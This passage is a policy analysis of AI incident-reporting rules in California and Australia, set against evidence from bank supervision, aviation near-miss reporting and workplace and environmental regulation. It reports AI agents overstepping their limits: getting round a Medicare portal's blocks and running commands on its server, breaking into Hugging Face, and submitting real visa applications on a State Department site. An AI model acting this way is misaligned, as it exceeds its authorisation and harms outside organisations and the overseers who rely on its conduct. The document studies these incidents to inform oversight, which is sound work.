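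On 18 September the governor asked state agencies for recommendations on stronger rules by 16 November. His order, *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), told them to consider placing independent evaluators inside large AI companies, having outsiders verify the companies' safety documents, and requiring a "kill switch". It also told them to consider widening the definition of critical safety incidents to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that companies had recently reported. The order gave the agencies until May 2027 to publish the criteria for certifying safety checkers. It did not change the companies' legal duties.

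Anthropic replied on 15 October and OpenAI on 20 October, according to iXBT's *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ*, a Russian trade press report. They disagreed most about who should be able to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic wanted to let the attorney general ask a court to suspend a model's release, internal use or further development once an independent review had confirmed a risk of catastrophic harm. OpenAI wanted to require developers to build shutdown mechanisms and use them when a threat arose. It objected to the term "kill switch" because no single button works for every system. A developer might need to halt a training run, isolate an agent or cut off its network access, and may be unable to switch off copies of an open-weight model on other people's machines.

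OpenAI's plan is quicker, but it only works if the company recognises the danger. In June 2026 OpenAI's on-call staff saw agents misusing the package store and advised that the test could continue, so a shutdown mechanism wouldn't have helped. Anthropic's plan would let someone outside the company force a halt, although an attack could easily be over before a court heard the case.

The companies also differed on outside checks. Anthropic proposed that developers publish risk reports at least every six months, and that these also cover internal models much more capable than their public ones. A common fund run by the state would pay the outside evaluators, so that they didn't depend on the companies they were checking. OpenAI proposed annual audits of whether a company follows its own rules, plus separate technical checks when serious risks arise in training, testing or internal use. It wanted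 California to develop common standards with NIST.

Both companies supported wider incident reporting, including when a model bypasses safeguards or acts beyond its authority. That scope is much broader than OpenAI's August wording. In October, Anthropic disclosed an incident that shows the difference. A model had been trying to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised.

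The table below applies the three definitions to four incidents. The answers are judgements based on the public facts, except for the state's own view of the Hugging Face intrusion.

| Incident | SB 53 today | OpenAI's August wording | The companies' October wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | No, according to the state | Yes | Yes |
| RubyGems | Probably not | Unclear | Probably |
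| German wiki | Probably not | Probably not | Probably |
| Visa applications | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |

The October wording covers most of what has worried people, but it could also cover many minor mistakes, since a coding assistant that deletes the wrong file has arguably acted beyond its authority. If every developer reported every such mistake, Cal OES would have to find the few important warnings among thousands of trivial reports.

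### Sorting and using the reports

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, discusses how to sort these reports as one of California's early choices. Singer and colleagues expect such decisions to shape how the state manages AI risk for years. They see SB 53 mainly as a way to produce evidence for later laws, with companies disclosing what they know and public bodies checking it. They also say California will need to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. One of the writers has since joined Cal OES and another Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI.

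*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief that the research organisation GovAI published on the same day as Newsom's order, notes that OpenAI had no duty to report the July intrusion to California but did notify EU officials. It recommends that reporting rules cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. With these two changes, SB 53 would probably have covered the intrusion.

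GovAI's other recommendations concern what happens after a report:

- independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
- more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer
- rules on which data developers must keep
- trials of legal protection for companies that report early and candidly
- plans to fix failures, with checks that developers carry them out and share the lessons

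The last of these matters most for whether reporting changes what companies do. SB 53 requires Cal OES to review a developer's report, but not to check that the developer has fixed anything. Cal OES could therefore receive every report on time and file it correctly without affecting the developer's next test. Rishi Bommasani told CalMatters the law's practical impact would depend heavily on how the state implemented and enforced it.

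### The complaint about Astra

Outsiders are already checking AI companies against the documents they publish under SB 53. In September the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times in 2026. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that in May OpenAI published the framework the law requires. In it, OpenAI promised to assess each new model for the risks of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to give each risk a tier from one to three.

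Forlini found no such tiers in the technical documents for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, an older internal policy which, according to the Midas Project, doesn't cover loss of control. OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complied. It says the framework is still the basis for managing the most serious risks, and that the newer document explains how its practices match particular legal requirements.

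OpenAI's reply doesn't fully answer the complaint. If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it seems to have broken a promise SB 53 required it to keep. If it assigned them privately, it still had to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. OpenAI might argue that the Preparedness Framework results meet that duty in substance. That argument is more plausible for cyberattacks than for loss of control. These are allegations, and the Forlini article reports no official finding that OpenAI broke the law.

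The possible fine is small, but the public could at least see that something was missing. To notice this, a campaign group needed only OpenAI's framework and the documents the company published with its models. Nobody outside the state government could similarly check what OpenAI sends to Cal OES.

### New York, Illinois and federal rules

Singer and colleagues say SB 53 inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's governor said SB 53 was the basis for the law she signed in December 2025, and CalMatters reported that legislators would largely rewrite that law to match California's language. New York's reporting duty begins in 2027.

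When other states copy California's law, companies that operate in several states can comply more easily, but those states can also copy a flaw. Arnold and Llerena found that existing state reporting laws arguably didn't cover the Hugging Face intrusion, which suggests that California's threshold wasn't unique. If California lowers its threshold now, its reporting duty could become broader than those of the states that followed it.

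Cal OES can also decide that a federal law, regulation or guidance document is at least roughly as strict as SB 53's reporting rules, and a company can then choose to follow the federal standard instead. A company that does so and then fails to meet that standard breaks California law. In principle, this could make voluntary federal guidance binding on a company that opts in. The October practices from CAISI, the NSA and CISA are one possible candidate because they cover near misses. A company might opt in to avoid reporting twice, but it would have little reason to accept a much broader duty than California's.

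Another candidate may come from the White House. Hoefer reports that its Super Intelligence Force said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and that it put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing the disclosure process.

### Whether the failure led to better rules

California published its recommendations on AI safety on 18 November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says the state should expand incident reporting, set baseline safety standards itself and require independent testing throughout training, development and release. The state should also be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its successors. Four outside experts advised on the report, and the state's Government Operations Agency consulted the Governor's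 Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES).

This goes further than either company's October proposal on shutdowns, because the state could act without waiting for a court or the developer. But the state would have to hear about the emergency in time, and the usual 15-day reporting deadline would have been too long for the July attack.

None of this was law by the start of December. Wolffe (2026), in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, reports that Newsom planned another executive order to help agencies prepare for bills that legislators had drafted from the recommendations. He wanted a special session so that the new laws could take effect immediately. The new legislature was due to be sworn in on 7 December, so the decision would more likely fall to his successor, Xavier Becerra, who had promised to act quickly on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority".

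California's duty to report failed its first major public test. A developer's agents had broken into another company, and although the state had a law about catastrophic AI risk and a portal for reports, the law did not require a report. It is harder to argue that this failure has already produced better rules, because the two auditing laws are voluntary for AI companies and the other measures were still recommendations or drafts.

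However, the failure made it easier to write a better rule. Because California already had a definition, it was clear which words had excluded the intrusion, and the governor could order officials to reconsider them. Within about a year, OpenAI went from lobbying against the law to asking for a stronger one. SB 53 was only partly responsible for these developments, since the public learned of the intrusion from Hugging Face and OpenAI, not from Cal OES. If neither company had disclosed the intrusion, the gap in the law would have helped hide it.

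Cal OES may also have received reports that haven't been made public. Its first annual report, required from January 2027, should show whether it reviewed any critical safety incidents in the law's first year. If it reviewed none, readers won't be able to tell whether no incident met the definition or a developer failed to report one that did.

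## The Medicare portal breach in Australia

When an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website in June 2026, Australia had no law requiring AI companies to report such incidents. OpenAI told the government anyway, but only after 83 days, and its email took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Both delays are unusually well documented because Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament on 23 November, after Senator Fatima Payman asked for them. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, used them to piece together what each side did.

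### What the agent did

An experimental internal model was researching how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, according to News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States), it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, where researchers look up totals from Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The site blocked some of its requests, but the model got around the blocks.

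OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, that the model had run commands on the server without an account or password. The model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI and the government say they have no evidence that it reached patient records, which are in separate systems. Information Age reported that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor".

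OpenAI changed its account of whether the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords. In its email of 10 September, it said it had found no evidence of this, and a later briefing for Gallagher repeated that account. But in its public apology at the end of the month, OpenAI said that the model had accessed credentials, according to A News's summary. On 24 September, Marles said that the agents' visits to three other government websites appeared "entirely normal", but days later OpenAI included all three agencies in its apology for unauthorised access. Officials still depended on OpenAI for basic facts after they had started their own investigation.

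### Where the 97 days went

The table gives dates in Australian time and counts in calendar days.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for tips from the public | 29 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 1 |
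| 15 September | The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's digital intelligence agency, hears about it | 4 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear about it | 4 |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public | 5 |

The announcement came 97 days after the breach and 14 days after OpenAI sent its email. OpenAI apparently didn't notice the breach for the first 54 days, and found it while reviewing old training and test runs after the Hugging Face intrusion. Of the 43 days from when OpenAI recorded the breach to the announcement, the company accounts for 29 and the government for 14.

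The notification lag depends on which authority was responsible. It was 34 days for ASD, 38 for the AI Safety Institute, and 29 for Services Australia if an unread email counts as notification.

For 29 days, OpenAI knew of a working way into a government server that the agency running the server did not know about. After the email arrived, the government left the portal online for another five and a half days, until 6 pm on 15 September. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, later said that the gap between someone detecting a flaw and someone exploiting it had shrunk from about two and a half years to about ten hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. By that standard, both delays were far too long. No report suggests that anyone else used the flaw in the meantime.

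The government's delay had ordinary causes. OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 am on a Thursday and nobody saw it for more than 35 hours, because the cybersecurity team checked the inbox once a day. The team started triaging the email on Friday afternoon and began testing for the flaw on Monday. On Tuesday the team confirmed the flaw, rated the impact "low", told ASD and took the site down. Garrett McDonald, the agency's security chief, planned to mention the incident to Gallagher's office at a regular catch-up two days later.

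Officials did not at first involve the AI Safety Institute, which had opened in early 2026. On Saturday 19 September someone in Gallagher's office asked McDonald whether the agency had involved it, adding, "we will get asked when they were advised". McDonald replied that the work so far had been on verifying the flaw, limiting the damage and searching for further intrusions. The institute's head contacted him soon afterwards.

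Most of these steps would have been reasonable for an ordinary software flaw, which is how OpenAI had described the problem. Its email reported a "security vulnerability" and arrived by the same route as tips from amateur researchers. Staff assessed the damage, which was small, but nobody seems to have had the job of asking what it meant that a foreign company's AI had broken into a government system by itself. Gallagher's briefing of 18 September said that the breach had no regulatory implications, but six days later Albanese promised advice on whether to refer it to the police.

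By then officials also had their own reasons for keeping quiet. When a company reports a failure privately, both it and the government can have an interest in delaying the news. On 18 September Gallagher's staff wanted to know whether OpenAI was about to publish, and McDonald said he would ask OpenAI not to disclose the breach without the government's consent. It is unclear whether OpenAI agreed. People who report software flaws often stay silent until the owner has repaired the system, but this portal had been offline for three days. Officials may still have wanted time to check whether the agent had gone further.

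### The deputy prime minister's meeting with Altman

Marles met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in early September, about a week before the email. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach about three weeks earlier. HeadTopics says only that the government was not "formally informed" until a week after the meeting, which does not rule out an earlier informal mention.

Marles probably left the meeting without hearing about the breach. Gallagher spoke to him about it directly on 19 September, while her team was informing other ministers' offices. She would have had less reason to do so if Altman had already told him. The tabled messages, as Information Age describes them, also contain no sign that anyone in the government knew before the email.

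Whether Altman knew is harder to establish. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to deal with technical people. If so, they may not have told their chief executive. Similarly, staff who saw agents misbehaving before the Hugging Face intrusion didn't alert the leaders responsible for incidents.

Whether or not Altman knew about the breach, the episode is a reason not to rely on meetings like this. If he knew, he could easily have told Marles, the second most senior person in the Australian government, but seems not to have. If he didn't know, Marles could have asked him directly and still learned nothing about it.

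### OpenAI's framework for reporting misalignment

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* appeared on 16 September, six days after the email. Misalignment here means behaviour that is inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. Under the framework, any employee can flag a possible case. Investigators then work out what happened, what remains unknown, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether to tell the public. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks:

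- **Ready for disclosure:** cases that need little further investigation, which OpenAI aims to publish within six business days
- **Minor investigation:** cases that need more technical review, which it aims to publish within 12 business days
- **Larger investigation, or "slow track":** complex cases, including those where OpenAI may have to notify someone outside the company, with no fixed deadline

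One of Gallagher's staff read about the two deadlines and asked McDonald on 18 September whether either applied to the Medicare breach. No public answer has emerged. The breach most likely belonged on the slow track, because it affected an outside organisation that OpenAI had to notify. In that case, the framework set no deadline for it. If OpenAI had treated it as a minor investigation and counted from 12 August, it would have published by 28 August, before Altman met Marles.

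It makes sense to allow more time before publishing such cases, because announcing a flaw in a live government website would help attackers. But the two deadlines are for telling the public. A company can privately warn a website's owner on the day it finds the problem, and the published tracks set no time limit for that warning. The cases that do the most damage to outsiders will tend to be complex, so they are the most likely to have no deadline.

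The framework is voluntary, and OpenAI decides which track a case belongs on. None of the six reports that OpenAI published with it covered the Medicare breach, which the company had by then disclosed to Services Australia. OpenAI cautioned that the six were not a complete account and did not reflect the full severity of the cases the framework covers, CNA reports. OpenAI also said it was working on ways to report safety incidents to the US government, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Reports to the US government would not necessarily help Australia.

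An older policy may explain why OpenAI chose the public inbox. OpenAI's *outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, which covers flaws OpenAI finds in other organisations' software, says it will generally follow the recipient's own reporting procedure and prefers security email addresses. Using the inbox would have been consistent with this policy. The policy works well when a researcher has noticed a weakness and reports it, but it is a poor fit when the company's own model has already used the weakness to break in.

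### What OpenAI told parliament

Albanese spoke to Altman the weekend he learned of the breach, and complained about the delay and the use of a public mailbox. OpenAI apologised for the breach and for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), dated 28 September. Kwon appeared before parliament's joint committee on AI in Sydney on 6 October. Altman had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

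Kwon said the company had waited because it "wanted to understand more of the facts" before it contacted the organisations affected, Information Age reported. In September OpenAI had attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was necessary, since the review covered billions of runs and a false alarm would have wasted officials' time. But Services Australia confirmed the flaw within two working days of starting to check it. OpenAI could have sent a two-line warning in August and kept investigating. Kwon accepted this, saying the company had learned that it was better to inform people "even with partial information" and through "all the right channels".

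He also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI hadn't sent the email. The agency had not detected an intruder on its own server in almost three months. Here voluntary reporting worked better than the earlier model of self-reporting would predict, because OpenAI reported a failure that outsiders would probably never have found. OpenAI may have expected the story to come out eventually, since many of its staff were reviewing logs and many journalists were looking for incidents after July. Or people at the company may have thought that Services Australia ought to know.

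OpenAI's practice seems to have improved quickly. Kwon said the company now monitored models in real time during training and raised an alarm if one used the internet in an unintended way. When an agent hacked a New South Wales government system in the week before the hearing, OpenAI told the state within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. If the 48 hours ran from the hack, the comparable delay for the Medicare breach was 83 days.

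This is one of the few cases in which the same company had two similar failures in the same country, one before its lateness caused a scandal and one after. The contrast is strong evidence that OpenAI changed its procedure, though the figure came from OpenAI and one incident is a small sample. It is weaker evidence about what caused the change. OpenAI had been tightening its monitoring since July, and by late September it had faced a prime minister's public anger, a parliamentary summons and the prospect of new laws. The agency's private exchanges with OpenAI can't have contributed much, since they had begun only days before Albanese went public.

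Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the committee that the company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems. He said it would tell the authorities of any such case "within a matter of days, or sooner". Both OpenAI and Anthropic said they would welcome mandatory reporting, which Kwon said would set "clear expectations". He added that OpenAI should have consulted more people when it designed its own standard.

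### The rapid review and the planned law

In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review into the breach, but none had become law by the end of the month. One was mandatory reporting, within a set time, of breaches and other harms caused by AI. According to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, a Czech trade press report, the accepted measures are due to become part of AI legislation planned for 2027, and for now companies still decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents.

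| Measure | What the government has promised | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| National AI standards | To publish them by the end of 2026, with a proper way to notify incidents | Whether they will bind anyone before the legislation passes |
| Mandatory reporting | A time limit | How long companies will have |
| Protection for prompt reporters | Some relief from penalties | How much |
| New AI safety regulator | Power to evaluate models and impose significant penalties | When it will start work |
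| Criminal offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model | To consider the options | Whether there will be an offence at all |

The possible offence responds to a problem with existing law. Australia already prohibits computer intrusion, as ITPro notes, but HeadTopics reports that the agent broke no current law. This is probably because such laws target people who intend to break in, and nobody at OpenAI is known to have intended this. Burke said that nobody should be able to argue that they "did not know the computer was loaded". A failure-to-prevent offence would avoid that argument, because prosecutors could focus on what precautions the company had taken.

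OpenAI is not expected to face legal consequences, although Albanese said on 24 September that there would "obviously" be some. The Australian Federal Police later told the parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The government owned the hacked website and could have made that report.

The protection promised to companies that report breaches will affect how well the reporting duty works alongside the offence. A company that reports promptly may give prosecutors evidence against itself. If the protection covers regulatory penalties but not prosecution, its lawyers may advise it to finish investigating before it tells anyone, as OpenAI did in August.

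### Dialogue with no recipient, deadline or duty

Marles said a central recommendation of the review was for Australia to engage with frontier AI companies to shape the technology. High-level contact was useful once the government knew about the breach. Albanese could reach Altman within a day or so, the apology followed about a week later, and OpenAI promised technical help for the affected agencies and a local task force with independent experts. Albanese said on 29 September that the company had been very constructive and open since the breach was revealed, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

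But nothing suggests that this kind of contact helped the government learn of the breach. OpenAI already had a record of it when Marles and Altman met, and reported it a week later to a mailbox that staff checked once a day. OpenAI did not have to tell a particular official by a particular date, so its employees chose both the recipient and the date.

If Australia had required companies to report a serious intrusion directly to ASD within five days of discovering it, the European code's limit for serious cybersecurity breaches, ASD would have heard by 17 August instead of 15 September. The rule would not have shortened the 54 days OpenAI took to notice the breach. It also might not have brought in the AI Safety Institute any sooner, unless it required ASD to pass the report on.

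Ministers could, without new legislation, ask every visiting chief executive in writing before they meet whether the company knows of any incident involving Australian systems. If Marles had done this, Altman would have had to ask his security team before the meeting, and the team had a record of the breach.

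## Evidence from banking, aviation, pollution and workplace safety

Each AI case so far involved a few companies under several kinds of pressure at once, so none can show what telling a government achieved by itself. Nobody has run an experiment in which officials learn of some AI developers' failures but not others'. Researchers have come much closer to such an experiment in older industries, where a district boundary, a lottery or an agency's internal cutoff led officials to treat similar firms differently.

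### Banks that see more of their supervisors

Bank supervision is the closest parallel to a private briefing, because much of it is confidential conversation. Supervisors at the US Federal Reserve meet managers often, read internal reports and raise concerns, mostly without telling the public. A simple comparison of closely watched banks with the rest would be misleading, since supervisors spend most time on the banks that worry them. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016, later revised) avoids this problem.

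The Federal Reserve divides the country into 12 districts, using boundaries from 1913. Supervisors in each district concentrate on its largest banks, so a bank gets more attention if the other banks in its district are small. In 2014 a bank with $24 billion in assets was the second largest in the St Louis district, but it would not have been among the five largest in the San Francisco district, where the fifth largest had $39 billion.

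Time records from 2006 to 2014 confirmed the pattern. Supervisors spent more than twice as many hours on top-ranked banks as the banks' size, complexity and financial condition would predict. Hirtle and colleagues matched each top-ranked bank with two similar banks that ranked lower in other districts, and compared their results from 1991 to 2014.

The share of troubled loans was about 25% lower at the closely supervised banks, although only weakly significantly so. Their earnings were about 40% less volatile, which is a firmer result. The benefits were largest in downturns, and the banks were no less profitable and did not grow significantly more slowly. Hirtle and colleagues estimate that increasing supervisory hours by 20% cuts earnings volatility by 9–10%. That makes a bank safer by about as much as an extra 1.5 to 2 percentage points of capital.

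Closer supervision made the banks behave more safely, even though they didn't receive significantly more written demands to fix problems. But all the banks in the study knew that ignoring a private demand could lead to a public enforcement action, a fine or limits on their growth. The study therefore measures the effect of more contact with a supervisor who has real powers. This limits its support for the strong claim, because UK AISI and CAISI lack such powers.

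The matching may also have missed some difference between the two groups, and nobody knows which of the supervisors' activities made the banks safer.

In the 1980s, an office move unintentionally tested the effect of reducing bank supervision. A federal supervisor of savings and loans (banks that mainly make home loans) moved one of its regional offices, and 37 of the 48 supervision staff left. Two field agents then had to cover almost 500 institutions, according to Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left*. The rules hadn't changed, but *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) found that the institutions made riskier loans, grew faster and became more likely to fail. The failures also cost more, partly because officials took longer to close insolvent institutions. In 1986 the supervisor sent in 250 staff from other districts, and an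 early draft of the paper (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2017) reports that the extra risk-taking then stopped.

Kandrac and Schlusche found no such pattern among otherwise similar institutions that had a different supervisor, which suggests that a slump in the regional economy does not explain the results. Their findings are strong evidence that rules do much less when nobody is checking.

Closer supervision doesn't have to slow an industry down. *The death of a regulator* finds that banks increased their lending to small businesses by roughly 10% after the US government abolished their savings-and-loan supervisor and moved them under a stricter one.

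### Inspections by lottery

The cleanest design comes from workplace safety, where California chose some workplaces for inspection at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that had been eligible but not chosen. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs than the others. The researchers found no effect on jobs, wages, sales or credit ratings, though a sample of this size could miss a small one.

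An inspector explains what is wrong and can also impose a fine, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from the advice and how much from the fine.

Inspections also seem to reduce injuries at sites that inspectors don't visit. *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections* studies federal inspections that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) assigned at random between 2001 and 2010. One extra inspection led to 2.2% fewer injuries that kept people off work at the same company's other sites over the next four years. The effect is small at each site but can add up across a large company.

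### Firms that report their own violations

A US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) policy resembles a voluntary channel for reporting AI incidents. The agency can reduce or waive some penalties for a firm that reports its own violation and commits to policing itself in future. Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that firms that did this later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators meanwhile shifted enforcement towards other firms.

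This is weaker evidence than the bank or inspection studies because the firms chose to report. A well-run factory may be more likely both to report and to improve, so reporting may have been a sign of good management rather than the cause of the improvement. An early version of the paper gives some support to this reading, because Toffel and Short found strong evidence of fewer toxic releases among facilities with clean records but no such evidence among those with worse records.

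*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examined when firms keep such promises and found that those with a poor compliance history were significantly less likely to do so. Short told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that watching firms works better than warning them. She and Toffel concluded that self-regulation is useful but cannot replace traditional enforcement.

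Regulators might therefore be wrong to ease scrutiny when a company with a bad record reports its own failures. The European Commission's follow-up questions to OpenAI and Anthropic may discourage candour, but the EPA research suggests that continued scrutiny makes a company more likely to keep its promises.

### How aviation collects near misses

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake about six weeks earlier and narrowly avoided a crash. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

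The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the following year. Pilots had reason not to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA to collect the reports. NASA, which has no power to punish anyone, has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976.

A report goes through several steps:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other worker describes an unsafe event to NASA.
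2. Analysts with aviation experience read the report and may ring the reporter to find out more.
3. NASA removes the names and other identifying details, and returns a slip that proves the person reported.
4. If the report reveals a continuing hazard, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it.
5. NASA adds reports to a public database and discusses some of them in a monthly bulletin for the whole industry.

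The reporter gets limited immunity in return. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it can still record it, but it will not fine the person or suspend their licence. To qualify, the person must have reported within ten days, broken the rule unintentionally, and had no recorded violation in the previous five years. The scheme excludes crimes and accidents. The immunity therefore covers honest mistakes that people would otherwise hide, and the FAA can still punish deliberate violations.

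NASA's aviation safety reporting system has received more than two million reports, so it clearly gets people to report. The reports describe events that accident investigators would never have seen, because there was no crash to investigate.

It is much harder to say how many accidents the system has prevented. Flying on American airlines has become far safer since the 1970s, but aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same period. In the month of the TWA crash, the FAA also ordered airlines to fit devices that warn pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. The reporting system was open to every airline from the start, so there is no group without it for comparison. NASA cautions that the number of reports doesn't show how often a problem happens, since people choose whether to report. The system may well have saved many lives, but no experiment like the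 California one has measured this.

### Telling the public

In 2009, OSHA began sending press releases to local newspapers and trade publications when the penalties from an inspection exceeded a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this cutoff as a natural experiment. A workplace with penalties just above the cutoff is probably much like one just below it, but only the first gets into the news. OSHA told only its own staff about the cutoff, so employers could not plan around it.

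In *Regulation by shaming* (American Economic Association, 2020), Johnson found that after a press release about one workplace, others in the same sector within about three miles had 73% fewer violations. Serious accidents fell as well. The drop in accidents matters because OSHA finds violations only where it inspects, and a press release could change which workplaces it visits.

The most quoted result, that one press release achieves as much as 210 inspections, deserves some caution. An earlier draft, Johnson (2017), found the same 73% drop in violations but put the equivalent at "at least 40" inspections. The conversion into inspections evidently depends a lot on the assumptions behind it.

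Johnson found no improvement where unions were weak, probably because a newspaper story helps workers only if they have enough bargaining power to demand safer conditions.

A 1996 law requires American water suppliers to give customers an annual report listing any violations of health standards. In *The impacts of the "right to know"*, Bennear and Olmstead (2008) studied 517 Massachusetts suppliers from 1990 to 2003. Larger suppliers, which had to mail the report to every customer, reduced their total violations by 30–44%. Severe health violations fell by 40–57%, according to the Transparency Policy Project.

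Because one state might be unusual, *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2022) repeated the analysis with more than 46,000 suppliers across the country. It compared similar suppliers above and below the size limits that determine how they must publish their reports. Disclosure reduced health violations by about 33%, and the effect lasted for at least the four years studied. But the paper found no robust evidence that mailing the report to customers added much to publishing it in a local newspaper.

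Public pressure doesn't explain these results very well. Few customers can switch to another water company, and suppliers responded in much the same way whatever their customers' income, race or politics. Baker and colleagues think suppliers most likely learned something from compiling the reports and changed how they worked, though the researchers had no data to test this. If they are right, a confidential report might do nearly as much good as a public one.

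The water data have weaknesses. Government auditors estimated that states correctly reported only 76% of health violations to the EPA. Suppliers can also avoid finding violations by carefully choosing when and where to sample, and earlier research found that some had done so.

### Separating contact, confidentiality, publicity and penalties

None of these studies isolates a single influence perfectly. The table shows what comes closest in each case.

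| Influence | Closest evidence | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with a supervisor | Banks with more supervisory hours had much steadier earnings | Supervisors could escalate to penalties |
| Confidential reporting | Firms that reported themselves to the EPA later improved | Better-run firms may be likelier to report |
| Publicity | Violations fell by 73% near a publicised workplace | Employers may also have feared an inspection |
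| Threat of penalty | Violations fell across a state after the EPA fined a plant | A fine is also news that other plants hear about |

The last row comes from a 2005 study by Shimshack and Ward, which Johnson's draft describes. When an EPA inspection ended in a fine, violations fell substantially across the state. Inspections without a fine had no detectable effect. Shimshack and Ward measured the effect on other plants, which had received no advice from the inspector and could learn only that the agency was willing to punish. Their result therefore need not conflict with the banking study, where extra attention worked without extra sanctions. A supervisor who talks regularly to a company may need to punish it less often, while the rest of the industry notices mainly fines and headlines.

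Of the four influences, confidential reporting matters most for the strong claim but has the weakest evidence. Aviation shows that people will report if they trust the recipient, and the EPA studies show that reporting firms often improve, but neither shows that reporting caused the improvement. The FAA and the EPA could also punish people or firms that stayed silent, so neither scheme tests a voluntary channel that isn't backed by rules.

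### How far this applies to AI

Hirtle and colleagues had to leave out the largest banks because no other district had a comparable bank outside its top group. A study of AI companies would have the same problem with nearly its whole sample, because only a handful of companies build frontier models. When one developer makes the news, the others hear about it the same day, so there would be no comparison group that the publicity didn't reach.

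Frontier AI developers are easier to supervise because there are so few of them. According to Johnson's draft, federal and state agencies carried out 75,000 workplace safety inspections in 2016, which covered less than 1% of 8 million workplaces. A government could assign full-time staff to every frontier developer for far less than it spends on supervising banks. The banking results are therefore more relevant to AI than their sample suggests, provided the staff have powers similar to those of bank supervisors.

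Large harms are also too rare for a count of them to show whether a reporting duty works. Suppose that each of five developers has a 5% chance of causing a disaster in any year, and that a reporting duty would halve it. Over 20 years we would expect five disasters without the duty and two or three with it, but either number could easily occur by chance in both cases. Bank researchers deal with this problem by studying bad loans and unstable earnings instead of bank failures. The equivalent for AI would be to study near misses, such as an agent leaving its permitted area without hurting anyone.

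Near misses are common, but nobody has shown which kinds tend to come before a disaster. They are also hard to interpret. OpenAI's list of incidents grew partly because the company was looking harder for them, so a regulator that judged the company by the total would penalize it for looking. NASA's warning about its own reports also applies here.

The speed of AI development creates a different problem. Baker and colleagues followed water suppliers for four years after disclosure began, and the bank study covers more than two decades, but a frontier model may be out of date within months. A patch for one model's weakness will lose its value quickly, while better logging or a clear rule about whom to tell should outlast the model. The water study suggests that suppliers made lasting changes to how they worked, which is encouraging.

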